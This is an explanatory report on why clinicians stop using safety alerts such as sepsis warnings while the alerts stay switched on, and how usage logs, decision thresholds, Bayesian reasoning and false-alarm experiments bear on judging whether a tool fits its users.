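# Silent Disuse of Safety-Relevant AI Tools: What It Reveals and How Usage Data Can Detect It

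## How people stop using a decision aid that stays switched on

A decision aid is software that gives a person a warning, score or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, courts and child-welfare agencies use these tools, and cars have them too. People often stop relying on a decision aid while it is still running. They close its warnings, leave it unopened or work around it, and nobody reports a problem. This silent disuse matters most for tools meant to prevent harm, because the organisation that installed the tool may still count it as a safeguard.

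In an ordinary case, a resident doctor on an evening shift opens a pneumonia patient's chart to check a blood result, and a window covers the screen with a warning that the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. She started treatment two hours ago. She can continue to the chart, open a sepsis "advisor" with suggested tests and drugs, or record why the patient needs no treatment. She continues to the chart, but the window reappears when she opens it again later. By the end of the shift, she has closed the same warning for three patients, including one from another team, and has not complained to anyone.

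The shift is a made-up example based on two studies. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes an alert with those three options at Penn State's medical centre in Hershey. The doctor's reasons come from *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with ten doctors and nurses in Chicago. They dismissed alerts when the patient was already being evaluated for sepsis, when another team was responsible for the patient, or when something more urgent was going on.

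### What a sepsis alert is

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) reports 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide, a fifth of all deaths, based on data published in 2020. Treatment works best early. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline, advises giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour of recognition when sepsis is probable, and within three hours when it is only possible and the patient is not in shock. Its panel rates the certainty of the evidence for both limits as very low, so the harm from each hour of delay can't be estimated precisely.

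The early signs of sepsis, such as fever, a fast heart rate and confusion, also occur in many other illnesses, so hospitals have software scan patients' records continuously. The simplest alerts add up points. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* sets out a design for five hospitals in which a patient gets one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or lower, one for 22 or more breaths a minute, and one for reduced alertness on a standard coma scale. Two points within 12 hours trigger the alert.

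A prediction model does much the same with more inputs, and with weights learned from past patients. Epic, one of the largest vendors of electronic health records, built its sepsis model as a penalised logistic regression on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Such a model multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps the weights small to stop the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A score above a set threshold triggers the alert. The review *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* found that the choice of threshold largely determines the staff's workload. The accuracy of real models also varies a good deal between hospitals.

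### Forms of non-use

Dismissing alerts, as the doctor on the evening shift did, is only one way people stop using a tool that is still running.

| Form | What happens | Silent? | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not opening | The user leaves an available tool closed | Yes | None, unless someone counts the occasions for opening it |
| Dismissing unread | The user closes an alert without reading it | Yes | A time-stamped dismissal, perhaps with a reason |
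| Acknowledging without acting | The user confirms the alert and does nothing more | Yes | An acknowledgement with no related action after it |
| Muting | The user postpones or suppresses the alert | Usually | A deferral or setting, then a gap in the alerts |
| Delegating the click | A colleague clears the alert | Yes | A response under the colleague's name, or under the user's if they share a login |
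| Working around | The user satisfies or avoids the tool's demands without using it as intended | Yes | Normal-looking entries, false entries, or nothing |
| Formal switch-off | The organisation disables the tool | No | A dated decision and a changed configuration |

Logs reliably record that someone dismissed an alert, but they are poor evidence of why. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) quotes a nurse in a Dutch hospital who said allergy pop-ups came so often that "you don't even read what the pop-up says". In a log, her clicks would look the same as those of a colleague who read every pop-up and disagreed. The reasons that staff enter for overriding alerts help a little. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that staff at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason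 for 37.7% of overridden alerts, and that 68% of the 13,461 reasons they typed were nonsense such as "CCCC". Such entries show that staff didn't take the reason box seriously, but don't prove that they left the alert unread.

Clinicians usually call the underlying state alert fatigue. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety primer, defines it as busy workers becoming desensitised to safety alerts, so that they ignore them or respond wrongly. In the primer's worst example, a teenager in hospital received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to "just ignore the alerts". Alert fatigue is hard to measure, and *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* relied on new metrics because no validated ones existed.

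An acknowledgement can be less informative than a dismissal. In *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, an abnormal reading flashed until someone acknowledged it. If nobody did, the nurse got a reminder after 15 minutes, and the alert went to the senior nurse on the ward after 30. A nurse might therefore acknowledge an alert just to silence it, and the time stamp would look like prompt care. What the clinician does next is more informative. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care doctors had opened and found that the doctors went straight to the patient's record in 208 cases, about a third. However, most of the 616 alerts only passed on information, and some of those presumably required no further action.

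Muting an alert can be deliberate and sensible. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that one alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients fired 1,243 times, and users chose "remind me next visit" 182 times. Users can also mute an alert by accident. At Penn State, recording a reason for not treating temporarily suppressed the sepsis alert, but nothing on the screen explained this. Of the 80 trainees who knew about the alert, 36 did not know they could suppress it.

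Delegation is sometimes intended. In the cancer clinics that *Managing Critical Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Oncology Settings* covers, alerts went to the patient's main clinician, while nurses and office staff worked through the shared inbox and marked messages complete. The log there shows who responded, but a log can't show even that when staff share logins. Five support staff at the Dutch hospital said that colleagues shared logins, though most interviewees denied doing so.

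Workarounds produce the most misleading usage records. One of Boonstra's physicians could not prescribe until he had answered a pop-up he had already answered four weeks earlier, so he made up the data, which would look like full compliance to an auditor. In interviews for *Health professionals' initial experiences and perceptions*, staff using an electronic early-warning system for children described writing readings on paper to enter later, and going directly to a colleague instead of using the system's messages. Other workarounds may not appear in the hospital's own logs. In *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (2026), 43 of 44 surveyed clinicians had done at least one work task in the previous six months with AI tools that their institution did not supply. The survey does not show that they had stopped using an official tool to do so.

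Formally switching off a tool is the exception, because someone has to decide to do it. Penn State planned to inactivate its sepsis alert temporarily. Of the 67 trainees who had found at least one of the two sepsis tools unhelpful, 59 agreed with the plan and one disagreed.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Whether this disuse is a loss depends partly on how often the alerts are right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 have sepsis.

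| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alert | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of patients who have the condition, here 5%. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients for whom the alert fires: 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays quiet: 760 of 950, also 80%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct: 40 of 230, or about 17%. A clinician mostly experiences the PPV, and it depends heavily on the base rate:

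PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

On a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, the same alert's PPV falls to about 4%. Lowering the threshold catches more sepsis cases but also adds false alarms.

The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss, or continue past without doing what the alert advises. If the staff override 200 of the 230 alerts, the rate is 87%. This does not necessarily mean neglect, because 190 of the alerts were false, but the rate does not show whether the 30 alerts that the staff followed were among the 40 correct ones. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, since an override may be a response to a duplicate message or a justified decision. An override is appropriate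 if independent reviewers judge that it was right for the patient.

### Tools that interrupt and tools that wait

Only tools that put something in front of the user have an override rate. Interruptive tools do this, typically with a window that the user must clear before continuing, so disuse leaves a long record of refusals. Opt-in tools, such as a dashboard, a calculator or a set of suggested orders, do nothing until someone opens them, so disuse leaves no record. Measuring it requires knowing how many times the tool could have been useful.

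Penn State had both a pop-up alert and an advisor that trainees could launch from it. Of the 80 trainees who knew the alert, only nine had ever used the advisor. Lack of awareness, not just rejection, could explain this, since 17 did not know that the advisor existed and 23 did not know that they could launch it from the alert. Yet 33 called it helpful, far more than had used it. Only 13.7% of the trainees invited answered the survey, so these figures are rough. Rejection was clearer elsewhere. An emergency department director interviewed for *Sepsis Diagnostic Excellence* said that the hospital had worked hard on its order sets but that "nobody uses them", because they included too much.

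*Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest figures, pooling trials of decision aids that clinicians were free to leave closed or to ignore. It defined uptake as the number of times clinicians used the tool divided by the number of times they could have. The average was 34.2%. It was 26.1% in studies that counted single events such as alerts, and 65.6% in studies that counted clinicians who had used the tool at least once, so how widely used a tool appears depends on the denominator. The trials differed too much for the average to describe any particular tool. Perhaps more importantly, only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported uptake at all.

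Turning a pop-up into a passive display is a popular way to reduce annoyance, and the Penn State trainees who wanted changes suggested it most often. It removes overrides from the log but doesn't necessarily get anyone to read the display. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded far more to interruptive alerts than to non-interruptive ones.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

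The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people work with many kinds of automation. They defined use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse as over-reliance that leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as neglect or underuse. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which can lead operators to misuse or disuse it. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever balanced false alarms against missed cases had ignored the base rate. Disuse includes open refusal as well as silent disuse, which nobody reports.

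Over-reliance is the opposite failure, so a rise in use is not necessarily a good sign. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Usage data from the ship would have shown high adoption. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (Meng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the 37 people with diabetes interviewed over eight years kept wearing their glucose monitors and insulin devices but largely stopped interpreting the readings and responded only to alarms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) finds that radiologists' interactions with an AI tool for blood clots in the lung changed over five years in ways consistent with either learning or automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked. A hospital that aimed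 for a low override rate could reach it by training staff to accept the tool's output whether or not it was right.

### What misalignment means here

Misalignment here means a mismatch between a tool and what its users are trying to achieve. The tool may predict something they don't need, deliver its output at the wrong time or to the wrong person, or take too much effort to use. This is a more modest sense than the usual one in AI research, where the term describes a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

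An alert can screen for the wrong thing. Penn State's software screened for a set of signs of inflammation known as the SIRS criteria. *Sepsis*, a review of how the definition has changed, points out that these signs are part of the normal response to an infection. An alert based on them can therefore fire for a patient whose body is responding normally to pneumonia. Three-quarters of the 67 dissatisfied trainees complained of alerts on patients who were not septic.

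An alert with a reasonable target can still fail if its threshold is wrong or it arrives too late. Two Duke University hospitals introduced an alert based on a general score for deteriorating patients, and it fired more than 175,000 times in a year. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to thresholds low enough to flag stable patients and to a poor fit with the nurses' work. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found that alerts in a children's intensive care unit often arrived after bedside staff had identified severe sepsis. Such alerts count as correct in the table above, although they come too late to be useful.

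Some alerts reach the wrong person. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, surgical doctors and doctors covering for colleagues said that a reminder about a heart-failure drug fell outside their role. They wanted to dismiss it for themselves and leave it in place for others. Other tools take too much effort to use. The Chicago clinicians wanted to check the patient's chart before they acted on a sepsis alert, but they had to leave the alert to do so and could not reopen it afterwards.

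The effort of dealing with each recommendation also adds up. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) draws on earlier work in which radiologists disengaged from AI output rather than reconcile it with their own reading. It recommends that organisations consider whether the system advises too often if engagement falls among experienced users. Withholding some advice could re-engage those users, but it may have the opposite effect on people who consider themselves less expert.

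Disuse and misalignment can each occur without the other. The 17 trainees who had never heard of the advisor could not use it, even if it would have suited them well. The physician who invented data to get past a pop-up had a tool that suited him badly, but his log looks like that of a compliant user.

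## When ignoring an alert is rational, and what an observer can infer from it

Checking an alert on a busy ward takes time away from other patients, so a nurse who ignores some alerts may look after the ward better than a colleague who answers them all. A short calculation shows when this is true. An observer who sees only the dismissals cannot easily tell whether the tool is bad, because people dismiss alerts for many other reasons.

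### The response threshold

Suppose that checking an alert costs C, in minutes and in interruption to other work. The check helps with probability p, and when it helps, it brings a benefit B. On average each check brings p × B and costs C, so it is worth making only if p × B is greater than C. Dividing by B gives the response rule:

p > C/B

If a useful alert is worth the effort of ten checks, C/B is 10%, and staff do better to ignore any kind of alert that is useful less than 10% of the time.

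The rule is a special case of the threshold approach, which Pauker and Kassirer worked out for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the formula. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a net benefit N, and treating one who does not have it brings a net harm H. The two options are equally good when p × N = (1 − p) × H, so the doctor should treat if p is above

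H ÷ (N + H)

The decision for an alert is whether to check it. An unnecessary check wastes C, so H = C. A useful check brings B but still uses C, so N = B − C. The threshold is then C/(B − C + C) = C/B.

Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers doctors who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. If the disease is improbable enough, they should neither test nor treat, and if it is probable enough, they should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only in between, where its result could change the decision. A text from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test that puts the probability of disease at 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% would treat after either result, so the test is of no use in that decision.

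The threshold varies from person to person. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold for treatment depends on how ill the patient is and how each clinician weighs the risks, and that it changes as the patient gets better or worse. C/B should vary in the same way. Two nurses who agree on how often an alert is right can still respond differently, and the same nurse can reasonably answer it at three in the morning and ignore it during the evening rush.

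### New information and PPV

A correct alert helps only if it changes what the staff do, so the PPV can be too high a value for p. Suppose an invented hospital has the same 1,000 patients as in the earlier example, but the alert's specificity is 85% instead of 80%. The alert still fires for 40 of the 50 patients with sepsis, and now for about 142 patients without it. Staff had already suspected sepsis in 30 of those 40 patients.

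| Alerts | Number | Share of all alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, and staff had not suspected sepsis | 10 | 5.5% |
| Correct, but staff already suspected sepsis | 30 | 16.5% |
| False | 142 | 78% |
| Total | 182 | 100% |

The PPV is about 22%, so staff find a patient with sepsis for every four or five alerts they check. But only about 5.5% of alerts identify a patient with sepsis whom staff would otherwise have missed, which means about 18 checks for each such patient. If C/B is 8%, finding that patient is worth only 12.5 checks, so staff who ignore the alert are acting rationally. A report on the tool's accuracy would still make them look careless, because the PPV is well above 8%.

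Suppressing the alert for patients whom staff already suspect of having sepsis would remove 30 alerts but leave the 142 false ones, so the share of useful alerts would rise only to 6.6%, still below the 8% threshold. Without that change, cutting the false alerts to 85, which requires a specificity of about 91%, would just reach the threshold. Giving the original alert to staff who had missed 15 of the 40 cases instead of 10 would also reach it. The tool's value therefore depends partly on who uses it, and may be higher on a ward with inexperienced staff.

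An alert can sometimes be useful even when staff already suspect sepsis, because it gives them a second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both assess the patient and both flag it, the probability is 83.1%, which could well be enough to start treatment. But the second figure holds only if the doctor and the AI draw on separate evidence. A sepsis alert mostly uses vital signs and blood results that staff can see for themselves, so its agreement with them counts for much less.

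The same paper defines the marginal value of an AI signal as the value of the AI's and the human's information together, minus the value of the human's information alone. This value depends heavily on overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. For example, if a clinician and an AI are equally well informed, each with evidence twice as precise as the background knowledge they start from, the paper's formulas imply that with no overlap the AI removes 40% of the clinician's remaining uncertainty, measured as variance. It removes 18% when half the evidence is shared, and only about 3% when 90% is shared. The AI's accuracy on its own is the same in all three cases, so a benchmark of that accuracy would not show the difference.

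*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reaches a related result by looking at errors. If the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, the human can follow strategies that guarantee an improvement. A hospital choosing a sepsis alert should therefore want to know how well the alert performs on the patients its own staff miss. There is evidence that a sepsis model in real use repeated suspicions clinicians already had.

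### From disuse to misalignment

The response rule starts from p, B and C and gives the best response. An observer who notices that staff have stopped responding has to reason in the other direction, from the response to the tool. The argument that disuse reveals misalignment needs four premises:

1. The users know their own goals.
2. They can judge whether the tool serves those goals.
3. They are free to stop using it.
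4. Nothing else explains the fall in use.

If all four premises hold, the tool probably does not serve its users' goals. Clinicians generally know what they are trying to achieve, although their goals can conflict with one another and with those of their patients. The other premises are less certain.

**Can users judge the tool?** In the invented hospital, one alert in 18 is useful. A nurse who answers her first 20 alerts has about a one in three chance of seeing no useful ones, and could easily conclude that the tool is worthless. If she then stops checking alerts, she won't see the evidence that might change her mind. Overconfidence makes this worse, because a doctor who believes she would have spotted every case anyway will count useful alerts as redundant, and she seldom learns when she was wrong.

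People can also overrate a tool. Amin and colleagues model a human who treats the AI's advice as independent of her own information when both draw on the same evidence. She counts the shared evidence twice and becomes too confident. In their model, the gain from using the AI is its marginal value minus a penalty for such mistakes, and the penalty always exceeds the marginal value when the overlap is high. She would then do better to ignore the tool, but she might keep using it because it often agrees with her.

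In an experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people's unaided decisions contained about 15% of the available information value, meaning the improvement in decisions that all the available information could make possible. The AI's predictions contained about 65%, but people's decisions reached only about 30% with the AI's help. People left most of that help unused, so low use can't by itself show that a tool has little to offer.

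Usage figures can partly reflect users' fear of being sued, which may keep a bad tool in use or discourage people from opening a good one. A nurse who expects a lawyer to go through the log after a death may acknowledge every alert, useful or not. If the system records that a doctor opened a risk score, a doctor who disagrees with the score may later have to explain why, and might prefer not to look.

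**Does anything else explain the fall?** There are several candidates besides a poor fit, and each should leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Rival explanation | Why use falls | Pattern to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workload | Staff have no time to check | Use recovers on quiet shifts |
| Overconfidence | Staff overrate their own judgement | Staff miss cases that the tool flagged |
| Staff turnover | Trained users leave and newcomers never learn the tool | Use stays steady among those who remain |
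| Skills learned from the tool | Experienced users now spot the cases unaided | They act before the alert, while newcomers still rely on it |
| Liability | Users avoid creating a record | Use depends on what the system records |
| Slow software | Each check takes longer | Use falls when loading times rise |

Staff turnover is easy to overlook because it can lower the response rate without anyone changing their behaviour. If trained staff answer 60% of alerts and untrained newcomers answer 20%, replacing three in ten of the trained staff with newcomers lowers the average to 48%. A manager who saw only the average would think the tool was losing its appeal, but the rate fell because the newcomers weren't trained.

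A fall in use is harder to interpret when users have learned skills from the tool, because it is then a sign of success. Suppose nurses have learned from a year of sepsis alerts to notice a rising breathing rate early. Fewer alerts now give them new information, and they are right to ignore the rest. Removing the tool could still be a mistake, since next year's recruits will not have learned from the same alerts.

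Slow software and heavy workload are only partly separate from misalignment as explanations for an ignored alert. Misalignment, as defined earlier, includes tools that take too much effort to use, so a tool that takes 40 seconds to load on a crowded ward is clearly misaligned. The model behind it may still be excellent, and retraining it wouldn't make the tool load faster. Heavy workload is harder to classify. A hospital that is briefly short of nurses has a staffing problem, but if nurses are too busy to respond to the alert on every evening shift, its designers didn't account for the ward's normal workload.

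### Whose goals count

The nurse bears most of the burden of checking, while the patient gets most of the benefit, so they can agree on every fact and still want different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such differences in their version of the model with a factor for how heavily the decision-maker weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. Doubling that factor doubles the threshold.

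In the invented hospital, the staff's threshold is 8%. Suppose that for patients, finding a case that staff would have missed is worth 100 checks, which makes their threshold 1%. An alert that is useful 5.5% of the time is then below the staff's threshold but well above the patients'. At three minutes a check, 100 checks take five hours. That seems a reasonable use of staff time if early treatment saves a life, but not if it only brings forward treatment that would have started soon anyway.

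*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that computer users who choose weak passwords and click past security warnings are being rational, because the effort of following the advice far outweighs a largely speculative benefit. The same reasoning helps explain why hospital staff ignore alerts, but it does less to excuse them. The security advice Herley discusses is meant to protect the people who ignore it, while a sepsis alert is meant to protect the patient.

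The five hours also come out of other patients' care, so speed is partly a safety goal. A hospital deciding whether to keep the alert should use a threshold that accounts for all its patients and the strain on its staff. Disuse is poor evidence of whether the hospital should keep the alert, but better evidence of whether staff will answer it in its present form, which depends on their own threshold. When the two thresholds lead to different decisions, reducing the burden of each check is usually better than removing the tool or ordering people to use it. Halving that burden in the example would lower the staff's threshold to 4%, and the alert would then meet their threshold as well as the hospital's.

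### Why people leave without complaining

Staff who think an alert is useless could report it, and the hospital would learn far more from a report than from another dismissal. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why staff usually don't. When a product or organisation gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. He conjectured that people are less likely to complain when leaving is easier. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, found considerable support for this in data on complaints about local telephone service, although their theoretical model left the link between complaints and competition open.

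Closing a pop-up takes about a second, so this kind of exit requires almost no effort. A complaint takes longer, mostly benefits other people, and may come to nothing. It may also harm the person's standing with colleagues. Research on nurses suggests that these deterrents matter. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) examined how nurses deal with everyday failures in their work. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same name, the study covered 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals and recorded 194 failures, such as missing supplies, broken equipment and incorrect information. All but one of the hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing probably doesn't explain what the researchers saw.

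The nurses usually responded with first-order problem solving, which means they got hold of whatever was missing, finished the task and left the cause alone. ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving Can Turn Short-Term Fixes into Long-Term Remedies* reports that 93% of nurses took the quick fix, and that those who report small failures risk being seen as complainers. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that caring for the individual patient took all of the nurses' effort, and that hospitals had "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". These nurses were dealing with missing supplies, not software alerts, but a useless alert is, if anything, easier to get past than a missing drug.

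Silence is therefore very weak evidence of whether a tool is any good. It may also increase with time. In one of Hirschman's examples, a public school declines and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, which leaves the school without the people best able to say what was wrong. Similarly, the clinicians on a ward who first notice an alert's faults may be the first to stop reading it, and a survey of active users will then miss them.

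Exit can sometimes lead to voice. Hirschman later wrote that in East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving drove those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. But everyone could see the East Germans leaving. When a doctor stops reading alerts, the colleague at the next computer doesn't know, and may assume that only she finds them useless.

### What a choice reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that preferences be defined by choices, so that economists would not have to make claims about what goes on in people's minds. On this view, someone who picks an apple when an orange is available reveals that she likes apples at least as much. Applied to alerts, this reasoning would make disuse conclusive evidence that staff prefer to work without the tool, since they could have used it and did not.

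The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains the main objection to inferring preferences from choices, which is that choices also depend on beliefs. Under the response rule, a deliberate dismissal shows at most that the user thinks p × B is less than C. She may think such alerts are nearly always false, that early treatment makes little difference, or that she can't spare the time. Her belief about p might also be wrong, in which case the dismissal reveals a mistake about the tool. An observer can't tell from one click which of these applies, and a click made from habit may not involve any such judgement.

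Roger Lowenstein's (2025) essay on Hirschman makes the same point with a restaurant example. A customer who says the hamburger is overcooked has made her complaint clear, but if she stops coming, the hamburger may or may not be the reason.

Choices also depend on which options people notice. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. The Penn State trainees who had never heard of the sepsis advisor had no considered preference against it. Choices don't necessarily reflect the chooser's own interests, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Amartya Sen's point that people also act out of concern for others and commitment to traditions or moral ideas. A nurse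 who stays with a frightened patient instead of answering an alert is acting on a preference that has little to do with her own welfare.

Continued use is also ambiguous evidence of a tool's value. Most research on this concerns social media, where companies have long used clicks as a measure of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Engagement is still some evidence of value, and pressing "like" is stronger evidence than a click. On a ward, opening an optional tool unprompted should likewise be stronger evidence than answering a pop-up that blocks the screen.

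The number of users matters as well as how much they use a product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) shows that a platform that looks only at the people who stay can mistake a harmful change for a good one. The change might drive some users away while the rest spend longer, which raises average engagement. A hospital that reports clicks per active user could make the same mistake with a decision aid that half its doctors have abandoned.

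### How much a fall in use should change an observer's mind

Since none of the premises is certain, the observer can only estimate how probable misalignment is. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. It needs a prior, which is the probability before seeing any usage data, and the probability of the data under each explanation. Suppose the prior probability that a tool is misaligned is 0.3. Use is likely to fall if it is misaligned, with probability 0.8, but use of well-suited tools falls too, with probability 0.4, because of workload, turnover and the rest. Then

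P(misaligned, given a fall) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.4)] = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.46

These inputs are illustrative, as are the others below. Nobody has measured them for a real tool.

With these numbers, a fall in use raises the probability of misalignment, but only to slightly below one half. The observer can learn more by checking whether the fall persists on quiet shifts, when workload is a poor explanation. Suppose the probability of a fall that persists on quiet shifts is 0.6 for a misaligned tool and 0.1 for a well-suited one. The remaining rows of the table follow by subtraction.

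| What the observer sees | Probability if misaligned | Probability if not | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use falls | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Use falls, on quiet shifts too | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Use falls, but only on busy shifts | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Use does not fall | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.13 |

The 0.72 replaces the 0.46, since a fall that persists on quiet shifts already includes the fall itself. The ratio between the two probabilities in a row determines how much the observer's estimate changes. A fall alone is twice as likely with a misaligned tool as with a well-suited one, while a fall that persists on quiet shifts is six times as likely. A fall confined to busy shifts lowers the probability that the tool is misaligned to below the initial 0.3, but only if the observer treats workload as a rival explanation. Someone who thinks a hospital alert ought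 to work on busy shifts would put different numbers in that row.

The prior matters as well. If an earlier trial had shown that the tool helped similar staff, the observer might start with a probability of 0.1, and even a fall that persisted on quiet shifts would raise it only to 0.4.

The 0.1 is probably the least reliable input. Looking at quiet shifts controls for workload, and perhaps for some of the fatigue that builds up during a shift, but turnover and learned skills would keep use low at any hour. If these two causes are common enough to raise the 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of misalignment drops back to 0.46, and the observer has learned nothing from the quiet shifts. On a ward where half the staff arrived this year, 0.3 might well be the better guess.

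## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and trust

In laboratory experiments, researchers set how often an alarm is wrong and randomly assign people to different rates, so workload or staff turnover can't explain a difference between the groups. False alarms made people in these experiments stop responding, especially when they couldn't check an alarm or had too much else to do. But participants also rejected accurate advice.

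### Crying wolf

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied false alarms by threatening people with an electric shock. Participants received three successive warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves before the shock was due. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, so Breznitz then varied how long people had to decide. Other experiments in the series varied the probability of the threat or tested whether explaining the causes of false alarms restored people's belief in the warnings. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) count the book among several studies in which frequent false alarms led people to respond slowly or not at all.

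Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, measured how closely people's response rates follow an alarm's reliability. The 138 students worked on computer tasks while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all of them or none. More urgent alarms and harder tasks changed the response rates only modestly.

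Matching is a poor strategy when true and false alarms look the same. If a share p of alarms is true and someone answers a share r of them at random, the share of correct decisions is

(r × p) + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

When 25% of alarms are real, a student who answers a quarter of them is right 62.5% of the time, while one who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If missing a real emergency is much worse than responding to a false alarm, the best choice is to answer every alarm. Answering a quarter of them is not the best choice in either case. A low response rate can therefore mean that people have noticed how unreliable an alarm is, even if they are not responding to it in the best way.

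Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while an alarm flagged faulty containers. In every group, the alarm flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The groups differed only in how many containers were faulty, from about 5% to about 82%, so the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) ranged from 10% to 90%.

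In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms had a PPV of 10% answered only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms had a PPV of 70% or 90% answered nearly all of them. Of the 35 students with a PPV of 50% or lower, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Since the researchers assigned the students at random, this is strong evidence that a low PPV causes people to stop responding. The number of alarms can't be the reason, because the error rates imply fewer alarms at the lowest PPV (about 42 per 100 containers) than at the highest (about 73).

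The results changed when students could look at the container's actual readings before they decided.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | One | Ignored most alarms |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked nearly all |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Still checked most |
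| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignored most; 3 of 12 students ignored over 90% |

In the second experiment, nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms at the two lowest PPVs. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking, since nine checks in ten found nothing and checking took time from the other task. By the experiment's scoring, the checking was nearly worthwhile. At a PPV of 10%, checking every alarm earned about 17 points more per session than ignoring them all, but the students with a PPV of 50% or lower sent on average 14 fewer orders than their counterparts in the first experiment, which lost them 21 points.

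Much of the ignoring returned when participants had a second task. The alarm was equally accurate in all four experiments, so an observer who saw only the ignored alarms could not have told whether to fix the detector, add a display or reduce the operator's workload.

### What people do when the alarm is silent

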